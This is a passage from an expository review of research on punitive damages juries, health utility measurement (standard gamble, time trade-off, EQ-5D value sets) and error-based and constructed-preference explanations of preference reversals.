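Awards can also be predictable without being coherent. Sunstein and colleagues cite figures from Karpoff and Lott that put average awards at $14.8 million in fraud cases and $991,000 in motor vehicle cases. If punitive awards rise with compensatory awards, fraud will tend to draw larger punishments than reckless driving, even if most people comparing the two would punish reckless driving more.

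Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells found some sign of such an effect in real verdicts. They reasoned that judges, who see many kinds of case, should compare across categories more than juries do. The ratio of punitive to compensatory damages was much higher in cases with bodily injury than in those without when judges decided, but about the same when juries did. This fits the theory, but the cases that judges decide may differ from jury cases in other ways, and Sunstein and colleagues doubt that judges routinely consider categories other than that of the case they are deciding.

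Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, argues that serious methodological problems limit what judges and legislators can learn from the experiments. Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike jurors at a trial, their participants read brief summaries, heard no lawyers and did not know how much the plaintiff was asking for. Knowing the plaintiff's demand could make awards more uniform by giving every juror the same anchor, but the plaintiff would be the one choosing it.

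Vidmar also points out that Exxon largely paid for the research. Exxon was fighting a $2.5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and the Supreme Court cut the award to $500 million in 2008. *Souter Causes Stir With Footnote in 'Exxon' Case* (Mauro, 2008) reports that the court mentioned the research but declined to rely on it because of its funding. The court still worried about unpredictable juries, partly because of a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages from an article by Eisenberg, Heise and Wells. In *Variability in Punitive Damages* (2010), they responded that their verdict data did not support this concern.

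The funding is a good reason to examine the policy claims closely. It casts less doubt on the basic finding that dollar judgments vary more than ratings. Decades of research on magnitude scales would predict that finding, and even Eisenberg, Rachlinski and Wells find it hard to reject. It is much less certain how much of that variation persists in real courts.

### Turning ratings into dollars by formula

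If jurors agree about punishment but not about money, a court could ask them only about punishment. Sunstein and colleagues propose that the jury rate the case and the court convert the rating into dollars, using a formula based on a large survey of the public. To test this with their own data, they fitted separate power functions for medium-sized and large companies, with the award proportional to the rating raised to some exponent. They compared simulated punishment juries, whose ratings they converted into dollars, with simulated dollar juries.

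The converted ratings came closer than the dollar juries to the public's median award in 25 of the 28 versions, and the typical dollar jury's error was 2.18 times as large. In one version with a median award of $1 million, dollar juries missed by about $913,000 and converted ratings by about $402,000. The test somewhat favors the conversion formula, because the researchers fitted it to answers from the same people whose answers made up the juries. The test also measures accuracy by closeness to the public's median, which may not be the right amount.

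Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary people may have little idea what sum would hurt a large company, so a formula based on their answers would be consistent but rest on guesses. Experts could instead set the dollar award for each rating, leaving jurors to judge only how bad the behavior was.

Many economists would also reject the ratings, however consistent they are, because they think punitive damages should make up for the times a wrongdoer escapes liability. If the harm is D and the probability of having to pay for it is p, total damages should be D/p, which leaves D(1/p − 1) as the punitive part. A company that does $200,000 of harm and has a one in four chance of being held liable should pay $600,000 on top of compensation, regardless of how outraged the jury is.

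Another proposal replaces the rating with a ranking. The jury would compare the case with perhaps ten sample cases, and the case's score would be the number of less serious ones plus one. Sunstein and colleagues prefer this to a rating because people agree more about order than about absolute numbers. They also cite an experiment by Saks and others in which awards for pain and suffering varied much less when people saw typical amounts or examples from similar cases. Such information gives jurors the modulus they lack. But whoever selects the sample cases can make a defendant look better or worse, and jurors who learn the conversion formula could adjust their answers to get the sum they want.

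The 1997 proposal would also use separate sample cases for libel, defective products and so on. This would make awards more consistent within each category, but not between categories. In the 2002 article, Sunstein and colleagues consider showing juries cases from other categories but decide against it, because jurors could not absorb a representative set and lawyers would argue for whichever comparison helped their side. They see more promise in an agency that sets a schedule of penalties across categories, or in judges who explicitly compare awards across categories when they review a verdict. In the experiment, comparison mainly raised awards for injuries, so judges would often need to increase those awards. Under current law, federal judges can reduce a jury's award but not raise it.

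## Standard gamble, time trade-off and rating scale in health

A health service with a fixed budget has to compare treatments for very different conditions, such as a drug that relieves chest pain and an operation that extends the lives of people with cancer. Many countries compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they produce. Each condition has a utility, which is 1 for full health and 0 for being dead, and the number of years lived in that condition is multiplied by its utility to give QALYs. Four years at a utility of 0.5 are worth 2 QALYs, the same as two years in full health. A condition that people consider worse than being dead has a negative utility.

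### Three ways to find a utility

Suppose someone imagines living for 10 years with severe angina, a chest pain that comes from heart disease.

In a standard gamble, the person compares this life with a risky treatment. With probability p the treatment gives them 10 years in full health, and otherwise it kills them immediately. The researcher varies p until the person finds the two options equally good. Expected utility theory values the treatment at p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, so

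utility = p.

A time trade-off involves no risk. The person compares the 10 years with angina with a shorter life in full health, and the researcher varies the length of the healthy life until the two are equally good. If every year counts the same,

utility = years in full health ÷ years with the condition.

On a rating scale, the person marks a point on a line from 0 (dead) to 100 (full health), and

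utility = mark ÷ 100.

The standard gamble and the time trade-off are forms of matching. People answer the first with a probability and the second with a number of years. The rating scale doesn't ask people to risk or give up anything.

*Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007) lists the average utilities that 60 healthy volunteers gave to angina.

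| | Rating scale | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate angina | 0.718 | 0.832 | 0.903 |
| Severe angina | 0.354 | 0.533 | 0.707 |

In the 10-year example, the averages for severe angina correspond to a mark at about 35 on the rating scale, 5.3 healthy years in the time trade-off, and a treatment with a 29% risk of death in the standard gamble.

All three methods rate moderate angina as better than severe angina, but they can give different results for which treatment does more good. Suppose treatment A reduces severe angina to moderate for 10 years, and treatment B extends life with severe angina by 5 years.

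| QALYs gained | Rating scale | Time trade-off | Standard gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A (better health) | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Treatment B (longer life) | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Treatment A does twice as much good as B according to the ratings, but little more than half as much according to the standard gamble. A high utility for severe angina makes each extra year worth more, but leaves less room for a treatment to improve the condition. (Morimoto and Fukui's text gives the standard gamble value for moderate angina as 0.93, not the 0.903 in their table. Treatment A would then gain 2.2 QALYs, still fewer than B.)

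The angina figures follow the usual order. In the 164 studies that Morimoto and Fukui reviewed, ratings strongly tended to give the lowest utilities and standard gambles the highest. People with asthma, for example, averaged 0.71 on ratings, 0.82 on time trade-offs and 0.88 on standard gambles. People with a kidney transplant were one exception, averaging 0.80 on ratings and 0.57 on standard gambles, although these averages don't all come from the same patients.

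### What raises or lowers each answer

Under expected utility theory, the standard gamble and the time trade-off could differ only because people don't value every year equally. Bleichrodt (2002) argues in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities* that three other influences also matter.

| | Effect on standard gamble | Effect on time trade-off |
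|---|---|---|
| Valuing later years less | None | Lowers the utility |
| Probability weighting | Usually raises it | None |
| Loss aversion | Raises it | Raises it |
| Scale compatibility | Unclear | Raises it |

The first influence includes discounting, which means caring less about later years. Suppose each year counts 5% less than the one before, and someone finds 10 years with a condition as good as 5 healthy years. The time trade-off gives a utility of 0.5, but the first 5 years carry 56% of the value of all 10, so the true utility is 0.56. The standard gamble avoids this problem because the condition and the good health after a cure both last 10 years.

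Probability weighting affects only the standard gamble. People tend to treat probabilities below about 0.35 as larger than they are and those above it as smaller. Most answers to standard gambles are well above 0.35. If someone answers 0.70 but gives a 70% chance a weight of only 0.55, their true utility is 0.55.

Loss aversion means that people give losses more weight than gains of the same size. In a standard gamble, people probably take the certain option, life with the condition, as their starting point. If its utility is U, the treatment offers a gain of 1 − U with probability p and a loss of U with probability 1 − p. Someone who gives losses λ times as much weight as gains will find the options equally good when

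p(1 − U) = λ(1 − p)U, or U = p ÷ [p + λ(1 − p)].

If λ is 2 and the person answers 0.70, their true utility is about 0.54. In a time trade-off, the person gains health but loses years, so loss aversion makes them give up fewer years than they otherwise would.

Scale compatibility has the same effect on the time trade-off, because people give more weight to years when they answer in years. Its effect on the standard gamble depends on which probability people focus on. Focusing on the certainty of the condition or on the risk of death raises the answer, and focusing on the chance of a cure lowers it.

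Loss aversion and scale compatibility have opposite effects on the time trade-off if the researcher reverses the question and asks how many years with the condition would be as good as 5 healthy years. Because the person now gives up health to gain years, loss aversion makes them demand more years, which lowers the utility. Scale compatibility still raises the utility, because it makes them accept fewer years.

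Most biases in the standard gamble raise its utilities, while those in the time trade-off work in both directions and may roughly cancel out. This could explain why, in Bleichrodt and Johannesson (1997), *Standard gamble, time trade-off and rating scale*, QALYs based on time trade-offs matched people's direct rankings better than those based on either other method, and did so better without discounting than with it. If the only problem were that people value years unequally, the standard gamble could not do worse than the time trade-off. Bleichrodt therefore warns that correcting time trade-offs for discounting alone could make them less accurate, because it would leave the upward biases in place.

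### Correcting for the biases

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, tested this account by measuring each person's biases and correcting for them. They analyzed answers from 97 students, who valued three health states by both methods and answered questions about gains and losses in length of life. The median student gave losses twice as much weight as gains.

| | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Time trade-off, corrected | Standard gamble, corrected |
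|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest state | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Middle state | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Worst state | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

The standard gamble gave significantly higher utilities for all three states before the corrections, but none of the differences was significant afterward. This supports Bleichrodt's explanation, but the result depended on the correction method. A gap of about 0.1 remained when the researchers fitted standard formulas to each student's answers instead of using the measured values directly.

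The corrected utilities also look too low. The mildest state involves only slight problems with walking and usual activities. Its corrected utility of 0.49 implies that people would give up about half of their remaining life to avoid it, whereas the official Dutch utility is 0.876. Agreement between the methods doesn't show that either is accurate, because overestimating loss aversion would lower the utilities from both.

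Other corrections have had mixed results. Van der Pol and Roux, in *Time preference bias in Time Trade Off*, found that adjusting for people's time preferences changed utilities by only about 0.03 on average, and they could not tell from their test whether the adjusted values were better. *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L* (2025) found that loss aversion did not explain why people trade off life years differently for children and for adults, but it cites another study in which correcting for time preference removed the difference.

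### Converting one method into another

Researchers can also convert one method's results into another's without explaining why the methods differ. Rating scales are cheap and easy to use, so some researchers have looked for a formula that turns ratings into time trade-off or standard gamble values. Morimoto and Fukui describe the results of several such studies as satisfactory.

One simple formula is

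time trade-off utility = 1 − (1 − rating)ᵃ,

where a is a number that the researcher estimates. The conversion is monotone, meaning that a higher rating always gives a higher utility, and it leaves 0 and 1 where they are. For the angina figures, an exponent of 1.6 turns the ratings of 0.718 and 0.354 into 0.87 and 0.50, close to the actual time trade-offs of 0.83 and 0.53.

But small errors in utilities can produce large errors in the value of a treatment. The gain from severe to moderate angina is 0.37 with the converted figures, but the actual gain is 0.30, because one converted utility is too high and the other too low. The unconverted ratings give a gain of 0.36, so conversion doesn't improve the estimate for this treatment.

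Converting scores from one method to another can work well only if both methods rank the health conditions in the same order. The conversion also doesn't show which method's scores are at the right level, and the level can determine which treatment a health service funds.

### Reversals that no conversion can repair

Some experiments have found true reversals of order, including the standard reversal with bets when the prizes are years of life. Neumann-Böhme, Lipman and colleagues (2021), in *Trust me; I know what I am doing*, asked 248 students of medicine and economics to recommend one of two treatments to an imaginary terminally ill patient. One treatment resembled an H bet and the other an L bet. The students also stated how many guaranteed years in perfect health would be as good as each treatment.

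In 59.3% of cases, students recommended the H treatment but put a higher value on the L treatment. Nobody did the opposite. When the students valued the treatments by choosing from lists of certain outcomes instead of writing down a number, the rate of these reversals fell to 48.4%. The same students reversed less often with money, at 55.2% for open questions and 37.9% for lists. On open questions about health, medical students reversed as often as economics students.

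Whether people rank health above other goods can also depend on the units they use to state values. In *Preference Reversals in Monetary and Life Expectancy Evaluations*, Chapman and Johnson (1995) found that people ranked health items, such as a treatment for perfect eyesight, above commodities, such as a day in Bermuda, when they stated values in life expectancy, but below them when they stated values in money.

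Scale compatibility can't explain every case. Stalmeier, Bezembinder and Wakker (1997), in *Preference Reversals*, asked 48 women to imagine living with metastasized breast cancer, with constant symptoms and a painless accidental death at the end. Of these, 34 preferred 25 such years to 50, and 33 of them confirmed this later. They should therefore have considered the 25 years equal to more healthy years than the 50, but 23 of the 33 did the opposite. In a second experiment, 14 of the 17 high-school students who preferred the shorter life also did so.

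The two lives differ only in length. If someone thinks extra years with the cancer are bad, giving more weight to years should make the longer life look even worse. A more likely cause of the reversals is a rule of thumb: people seem to have picked a percentage and applied it to whatever number they saw. On average, those who reversed equated 50 years with 27.2 healthy years and 25 years with 13.9, about 55% in both cases.

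Taken at face value, these answers mean that extending life with this cancer from 25 to 50 years would gain 13.3 QALYs, although everyone who gave them preferred not to have the extra years. Living 25 or 50 years with metastasized cancer is unrealistic, but Stalmeier and colleagues found the same pattern for 10 or 20 years with frequent migraines. When they pointed out the inconsistency to seven of the women, only one changed her answers, and not by enough to remove the reversal.

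A reversal can also change whether a condition counts as better or worse than death, and so whether keeping someone alive counts as a benefit. In a 1997 study by Robinson, Dolan and Williams, described in *A New Preference Reversal in Health Utility Measurement* (Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades, 2007), most people rated some health states above death, but many then chose death over 10 years in those states. People tended to put death at the bottom of the rating scale and to ignore how long the state would last.

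Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades found a similar conflict in interviews with 300 Spanish adults, who ranked death and several possible outcomes of a stroke. The participants then chose between two treatments, each with a 75% chance of restoring normal health. The patient would die if the first treatment failed, but would survive with one of the ranked stroke outcomes if the second failed. Anyone who ranked that outcome above death should have chosen the second treatment.

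In one state, a person needed help with walking or with basic activities such as washing and eating. Of the 150 people who considered it, 49 ranked it above death but chose the treatment that risked death, while only one did the opposite.

In a second experiment, 100 people produced their ranking by repeatedly choosing the best of the remaining states, so every answer was a choice. Of the participants, 33% ranked the same state above death but chose the treatment that risked death, and nobody did the opposite. The conflict was even greater with a standard gamble, where 42% had ranked the state above death but preferred a treatment with a 0.1% chance of normal health and a 99.9% chance of death to living in that state.

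The difference between choosing and matching can't explain this result. Bleichrodt and Pinto Prades suggest that people may expect to be disappointed if they survive a failed treatment, but not if they die. Alternatively, choosing death outright may raise moral concerns, such as those about euthanasia, that are less prominent when death is only a risk. Random error probably also contributes. When the researchers re-interviewed 50 people from the first experiment, only about half of those who had reversed their preferences did so again. But random error is unlikely to explain such a one-sided pattern.

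### Combining time trade-offs with choices

Health services usually have patients fill in a questionnaire called the EQ-5D instead of running a new valuation study for every condition. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version has five levels for each, from no problems to the most severe, which makes 3,125 possible health states. A value set, based on interviews with the public, gives each state a utility.

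Interviewers use a composite time trade-off, which also works for states worse than death. For these states, the person compares a shorter life of x healthy years with 10 healthy years followed by 10 years in the state. The utility is (x − 10) ÷ 10, so someone who answers 4 gives the state a utility of −0.6. The lowest possible utility is −1, so researchers often use a Tobit model, which allows for people who would have gone lower.

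Many studies add a discrete choice task, in which people see two health states and pick the better one. A hybrid model then estimates a single set of utilities from both kinds of answer. Write d(A) for the total loss of utility in state A, found by adding up the losses for its problems. The model assumes that:

- the time trade-off answer for A is 1 − d(A), plus an error
- the probability of choosing A over B is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ[d(B) − d(A)]))

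The number θ converts differences in utility into choice probabilities. If θ is 10 and A's utility is 0.1 higher than B's, about 73% of people will choose A. The choices show how much worse one problem is than another, but not how either compares with death, so the zero point comes entirely from the time trade-offs.

The key assumption is that both tasks reveal the same losses, apart from the conversion factor θ. AI developers make a similar assumption when they train one model on both ratings and comparisons. Suppose the time trade-offs alone give losses of 0.30 for severe pain and 0.10 for poor mobility, while the choices alone give weights of 1.5 and 1.0. Matching these weights requires a θ of 5 for pain but 10 for mobility, so no single θ fits both. The hybrid model will still produce estimates, but they will be a compromise that depends on how many answers each task provides and how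 noisy those answers are, not on which task better reflects what people want.

The tasks can be expected to disagree somewhat because the prominence effect could make the most important dimension count for more in choices. Health economists have also found differences between utilities from choice experiments and those from time trade-offs and standard gambles. Researchers can check for such disagreement by estimating the losses from each task separately and seeing whether they are proportional.

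Recent value sets differ in how they handle the two kinds of data. *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria* (2026) modeled the two kinds separately and together, using answers from 1,200 interviews. Its researchers preferred a hybrid Tobit model, which gives the worst state a utility of −0.733. Addo, Mulhern and colleagues (2025), in *OD04 The EQ-5D-5L Value Set For Ghana*, also tried separate and combined models, using data from 300 adults. They chose between the models by criteria such as logical consistency and statistical significance, which don't directly test whether the two tasks agree.

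The United Kingdom has moved away from the hybrid approach. Researchers published a hybrid value set for England in 2018, but an independent review raised concerns about how interviewers had conducted some time trade-offs and how the model treated inconsistent answers. Those criticisms remain contested. In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) present a replacement based only on time trade-offs from 1,200 new interviews. They excluded answers that participants said they would reconsider.

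Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied both value sets to the same 7,169 questionnaires. The average utilities were almost identical, at 0.891 for the new set and 0.885 for the hybrid. But among people who described their health as very bad, the average was 0.243 with the new set and 0.313 with the hybrid, a difference due mainly to how the sets value pain. The worst possible state has a utility of −0.567 in the new set and −0.285 in the hybrid. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the choice data, because the sets also differ in their samples, interviews and models.

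The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses whether treatments are worth their cost to the health service in England, adopted the new set in August 2026. It had previously converted five-level answers to an older value set, which gave an average utility of 0.833 for the same questionnaires. NICE reports that the switch raised the median QALY gain by 13.7% for cancer medicines and lowered it by 37.0% for non-cancer medicines that did not affect survival. As in the angina example, higher utilities favor treatments that extend life over those that only improve its quality. NICE nevertheless does not expect the change to significantly harm patients' access to these medicines, partly because even a small price cut can substantially reduce the cost per QALY.

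## Constructed preferences or errors around true values

Health economists who correct a time trade-off for loss aversion, or fit one set of utilities to two kinds of answer, assume that people have a true utility and that the questions distort it. Slovic doubts this. To illustrate the idea that people construct their preferences when they answer, he quotes a story about three baseball umpires that Tversky and Thaler used in 1990. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

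The first umpire's view is that people have values, much as they have a body temperature, but may report them badly. The second umpire's view is that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The third umpire's view is that people often form a value only when someone asks for it. Preference reversals are hard to reconcile with the second view, but researchers still disagree about the other two.

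### Four accounts of where an answer comes from

Slovic argues that people construct their preferences when they are asked for them. The psychologists John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson agree, and argue that people have several methods of deciding, some quick and some laborious, and pick one to suit the task. They may use one method to choose and another to set a price. The best argument for constructed preference is that it led Lichtenstein and Slovic to predict the reversal with bets before anyone had observed it, and that it also applies to reversals involving road safety and delayed payments.

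The economist Charles Plott, who had tried to discredit the reversal in 1979, later proposed that people discover their preferences through practice. On this view, someone who has never sold a gamble may answer badly at first but will settle on consistent answers after enough attempts with real consequences. The strongest support comes from experimental markets in which reversals disappeared.

A third account holds that people have true values but report them with random error, because people answer inconsistently even when the question stays the same. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, describe a 1951 experiment in which Mosteller and Nogee offered people the same gambles up to 14 times. One person always refused a gamble when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted it when the prize was 16 cents. Between those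 amounts, the acceptance rate rose gradually from 7% to 93%. If answers vary this much within one task, some will also disagree between tasks, and a theory of reversals has to explain only the disagreements that random error does not.

Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an account of the preference reversal phenomenon*, propose instead that a preference can be a range. Someone might be sure that a bet is worth more than $3 and less than $12, but have no firm view about any sum between $5 and $9. On the error account, one sum in that range is right and the others are mistakes, whereas on the imprecision account none is more correct than the rest. Annotators may likewise have no firm view about which of two AI answers is better.

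The four accounts lead to different expectations.

| | Repeating the question | Direction of reversals | Size of the gap between price and choice | Response times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Each kind of answer may settle down, but the gap remains | Depends on the kind of answer | Can be large | Depend on the method people use |
| Discovered | The gap shrinks with feedback | One-sided at first, then balanced | Shrinks with practice | Fall as people learn |
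| True value with error | Answers scatter around one value | Balanced unless errors are skewed | Small gaps are the most common | Longest when the options are close |
| Imprecise | Answers move about within a range | Depends on where the range leaves room | No wider than the range | Longest inside the range |

Response times are the least useful of these tests. Practice speeds up almost any task, and most accounts can explain why close decisions are slow. Carlos Alós-Ferrer and others reported in 2016 that choices took longer when they were part of a reversal. This suggests that reversals are more common when people find it hard to decide, as the error and imprecision accounts predict. The finding doesn't explain why most reversals go in the same direction.

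### The simplest error model

In the model that Lichtenstein and Slovic tested in 1971, a share p of people truly prefer the H bet, and people make independent mistakes with probability r when choosing and s when ordering the prices. As before, a and d are the shares who favor the H bet and the L bet, respectively, in both tasks, and b and c are the shares of standard and non-standard reversals.

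The formula for p comes from two steps. First, subtract the reversals from the consistent answers:

(a + d) − (b + c) = (1 − 2r)(1 − 2s)

This depends only on the error rates. If people never made mistakes it would be 1, and if they answered either task at random it would be 0. Second, measure how far choices and prices vary together, using their covariance:

ad − bc = p(1 − p)(1 − 2r)(1 − 2s)

Choices and prices vary together only because both reflect the true preference, so the covariance is largest when people are evenly split and make few mistakes. Dividing the second equation by the first removes the error rates and gives the formula from the 1971 test:

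p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

One model treats reversals as random errors around true preferences. It assumes that a proportion p of people truly prefer a bet with a high chance of a small win to one with a low chance of a large win, and that people make errors independently, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Tversky and colleagues reported results that can test this model in their study of three explanations of reversals. The high-chance bet was both chosen and priced higher in 29% of cases, and the low-chance bet in 22%. In 45% of cases people chose the high-chance bet but priced the other higher, and in 4% they did the opposite. Under the model, p(1 − p) should equal (0.29 × 0.22 − 0.45 × 0.04) / ((0.29 + 0.22) − (0.45 + 0.04)), which is 0.0458 / 0.02, or about 2.3. But p(1 − p) can't be more than 0.25, so the model can't fit these results.

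The figure of 2.3 is imprecise because the shares are rounded and the denominator is close to zero. If each share were off by half a percentage point, the figure could be as low as about 1.3, which is still five times too high.

It matters more that the shares combine different people and different bets. The formula still works if the people and bets differ only in p, but not if their error rates differ. Suppose half of the people truly prefer the H bet, choose correctly 90% of the time, and price the bets in the right order half the time. The other half truly prefer the L bet, price correctly 90% of the time, and choose correctly half the time. The four shares would then be 25%, 45%, 5% and 25%, close to the actual ones. But the error rates in this example depend on which bet is truly better, which is already a kind of bias because mistakes push choices toward the H bet and prices toward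 the L bet.

Braga tests the simple model more fairly than the 1971 article did, by finding the values of p, r and s that best fit each of the three early experiments. In the best fit for the first experiment, only 12% of students truly preferred the H bet, students chose the wrong bet 46% of the time, and they never priced the bets in the wrong order. Even this unlikely combination does not fit the data, and the model also fails to fit the other two experiments.

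### How random errors can favor one bet

If people made no mistakes when choosing, 74% of them would have to prefer the H bet to reproduce the shares in Tversky and colleagues' study. Of these, 61% would have to price the bets in the wrong order, compared with 15% of those who prefer the L bet. Random pricing would get the order wrong only half the time, so the errors can't be equally likely to favor either bet.

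Random prices can produce such errors, as Braga's example of an inattentive person showed. Suppose that only half of the prices are random for the same two bets, H (a 97% chance of £8) and L (a 31% chance of £32). By Braga's formula, someone who values H at £6.50 and L at £5 will price L higher 57% of the time, while someone who values H at £6 and L at £7 will price H higher only 11% of the time. These are close to the required rates, but Braga considers such wild prices unrealistic. Most errors are probably smaller and more evenly spread around the true value.

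In *Preference reversals and probabilistic choice*, Blavatskyy gets a similar result without assuming that people sometimes name prices at random. In this model, people compare what each option adds to what both have in common. For example, a 70% chance of $12 (the H bet) and a 25% chance of $40 (the L bet) both offer at least a 25% chance of at least $12. The H bet adds a 45% chance of $12, and the L bet raises the prize from $12 to $40. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing a bet is its advantage divided by the sum of the two advantages.

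Suppose the person's satisfaction with money grows with its square root. The advantages are then

- H bet: 0.45 × √12 ≈ 1.56
- L bet: 0.25 × (√40 − √12) ≈ 0.72

and the person chooses the H bet 69% of the time, because 1.56 is 69% of the total. The model treats pricing as a series of imagined choices between the bet and different sums. It makes the probability that a price is below $5, for instance, equal to the probability of choosing a sure $5 over the bet.

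This person's true values are $5.88 for the H bet and $2.50 for the L bet. Half of their prices for the L bet are below $2.50, but the prices above $2.50 can be much further from it, and 22% are above $12. They therefore price the L bet above the H bet 42% of the time. If choices and prices vary independently, 29% of their answers will be standard reversals and 18% non-standard ones, even though they truly prefer the H bet and have no bias toward either.

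This imbalance of about 10 percentage points is much smaller than the 41 points in Tversky and colleagues' study. The model can also be tested by having the same person price both bets many times. The bet they truly prefer should have the higher median price, because random errors of this kind spread prices out but do not move the median.

Imprecise preferences can also favor one bet in pricing, an argument Loomes and Pogrebna trace to an unpublished 1986 paper by MacCrimmon and Smith. Nobody would price a 70% chance of £15 above £15, but someone unsure what a 30% chance of £40 is worth could name any sum up to £40 without obviously making a mistake. If people pick a price from the range that seems reasonable, they can therefore go higher for the L bet.

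The argument predicts the opposite when people state what chance of winning £60 would be as good as each bet. Any chance up to 70% could be reasonable for the H bet, but a chance above 30% would be too high for the L bet. The range of reasonable answers is now wider for the H bet, so non-standard reversals should be more common. Butler and Loomes found both patterns. With prices, about 50% of cases were standard reversals and 1% were non-standard. With probabilities, about 5% were standard and 18% non-standard.

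Scale compatibility makes the same prediction, so the experiment supports the imprecision account without ruling out its main rival.

Braga also considers a model in which people make no errors but their preferences change from moment to moment. Suppose someone in a good mood values the H bet at $4 and the L bet at $3, and in a bad mood values them at $2 and $1. They always choose the H bet. But if they price the L bet in a good mood and the H bet in a bad one, they price the L bet higher. This happens a quarter of the time if both moods are equally common. Models like this can match the usual results exactly, but only with patterns of preferences that Braga finds hard to justify.

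### Repeating the same question

A single choice and a single pair of prices can't show how often a person makes mistakes, so a researcher can adjust the error rates until a model fits. Repeating the questions prevents this. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume that a person's true preference stays the same within a block of questions, so if the person answers the same question differently within a block, at least one answer is an error.

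If someone makes a mistake with probability r each time, two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2r(1 − r). For example, if 18% of repeated choices differ, the error rate is 10%. If the order of repeated prices also differs 18% of the time, the simple model predicts 9% standard and 9% non-standard reversals, whatever the value of p, so it could not explain a rate of 45%.

Schmidt and Hey (2004), in *Are Preference Reversals Errors*, had people answer on five occasions, three times with choices and twice with selling and buying prices. They concluded that a considerable fraction of reversals were pricing errors and that choice errors played only a minor role. They also ruled out scale compatibility as the only important explanation. But a price that is an error in the sense that it does not fit the person's other choices is not necessarily random. To show that it is random,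 researchers need to see whether the person names a different price when asked again.

Loomes and Pogrebna tested this in two experiments. In the first, they used 101 participants' choices to estimate how much they valued two bets, rather than asking them directly. One bet was a 70% chance of £15 and the other a 30% chance of £40. Participants chose between each bet and every whole-pound sum from £4 to £12, four times each, with other questions in between. The more often someone chose the bet, the higher its estimated value. Participants also chose between the two bets eight times.

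With these choice-based values, reversals almost disappeared. Only 10 people usually chose one bet but had a higher choice-based value for the other. Nine of them reversed in the standard direction and one in the opposite direction. For all 10, the two values differed by at most £1.50.

The second experiment used an 80% chance of £12 and a 25% chance of £50. The 184 participants made the same kinds of choice and also priced each bet four times under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak scheme. The researchers avoided words such as "price" and "sell" to make pricing as similar to choosing as possible. Participants moved a slider, which always started at zero, to show which sums they would take instead of the bet.

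| | Values from repeated choices | Values people stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the H bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| Average value of the L bet | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| People who valued the L bet more | 46 | 156 |
| Standard reversals | 12 | 117 |
| Non-standard reversals | 1 | 1 |

Each person's stated value is a median, so random errors should largely have canceled out. Yet 94% of people had a median for the L bet that was higher than their choice-based value. Among those who made standard reversals, 85 chose the H bet all eight times but had a median value for the L bet above £12, the most the H bet could pay. Loomes and Pogrebna point out that Blavatskyy's model can't produce this result with these bets.

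Carelessness can't explain it either. Of the 184 participants, 144 gave the same answer all eight times when they chose between the two bets. Prices were less consistent, especially for the L bet, where the standard deviation of each person's four prices averaged £4.32. But random prices between zero and £50 would have had a standard deviation of about £14, and £4.32 is also well below the average gap between the two values of the L bet, which was £11.77.

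The results also count against explaining everything by imprecision. When people could take a sure £11 instead of the L bet, they did so 85% of the time. So for most people, £11 was at or above the top of the range in which their choices varied, yet the average stated value was £7 higher. To explain this by imprecision, we would have to assume that pricing creates a different range from choosing, which is close to accepting that people construct their preferences.

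Loomes and Pogrebna found a small excess of standard reversals in both experiments, even when people only made choices. Intransitive preferences may explain this excess, but the design also helps to show why earlier evidence of intransitivity is uncertain. Suppose 100 people are indifferent between the two bets and have the same choice-based value for both, but their choices about the L bet are more variable. When offered a sure sum somewhat above that value, they choose the L bet instead 27% of the time and the H bet 7% of the time. If they make each choice once, about 13 people will choose the H bet over the L bet, the L bet over the sum, and the sum over the H bet. About 3 will make the three opposite choices. This imbalance can therefore appear even if nobody's underlying preferences are intransitive.

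Noise also does not explain most reversals with delayed payments. *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (Li and Loomes, 2022) found about as many reversals as Tversky and colleagues had, even after allowing for considerable variability and imprecision in people's answers. It disagrees with the earlier study about what causes most of the reversals.

### Answering with money or with a probability

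If noise affects a person's answers in every task, a model of that noise should predict how often reversals occur, however the researcher asks about preferences. Collins and James (2015) tested this in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* with 60 people, who each made 90 decisions. One randomly drawn decision determined payment.

In the usual task, people stated the smallest sum they would accept for a bet. In a reversed version, they started with a sum of money and stated the lowest chance of winning a prize for which they would give up the money. If a randomly drawn chance was higher than their answer, they exchanged the money for a bet with that chance of winning. In two other tasks, people compared bets with chances of winning $80. They then chose between the bets in each pair. Collins and James used Blavatskyy's model to estimate each person's attitude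 to risk and level of noise, and calculated how many reversals the model implied.

| What people stated | Standard: actual | Standard: model | Non-standard: actual | Non-standard: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum as good as a bet | 45.0% | 20.6% | 2.7% | 20.3% |
| Chance of a prize as good as a sum | 17.0% | 22.9% | 10.3% | 9.6% |
| Chance of $80 as good as a bet | 15.7% | 15.6% | 16.0% | 16.5% |
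| Chance of a smaller prize as good as a chance of $80 | 7.7% | 4.6% | 32.7% | 36.8% |

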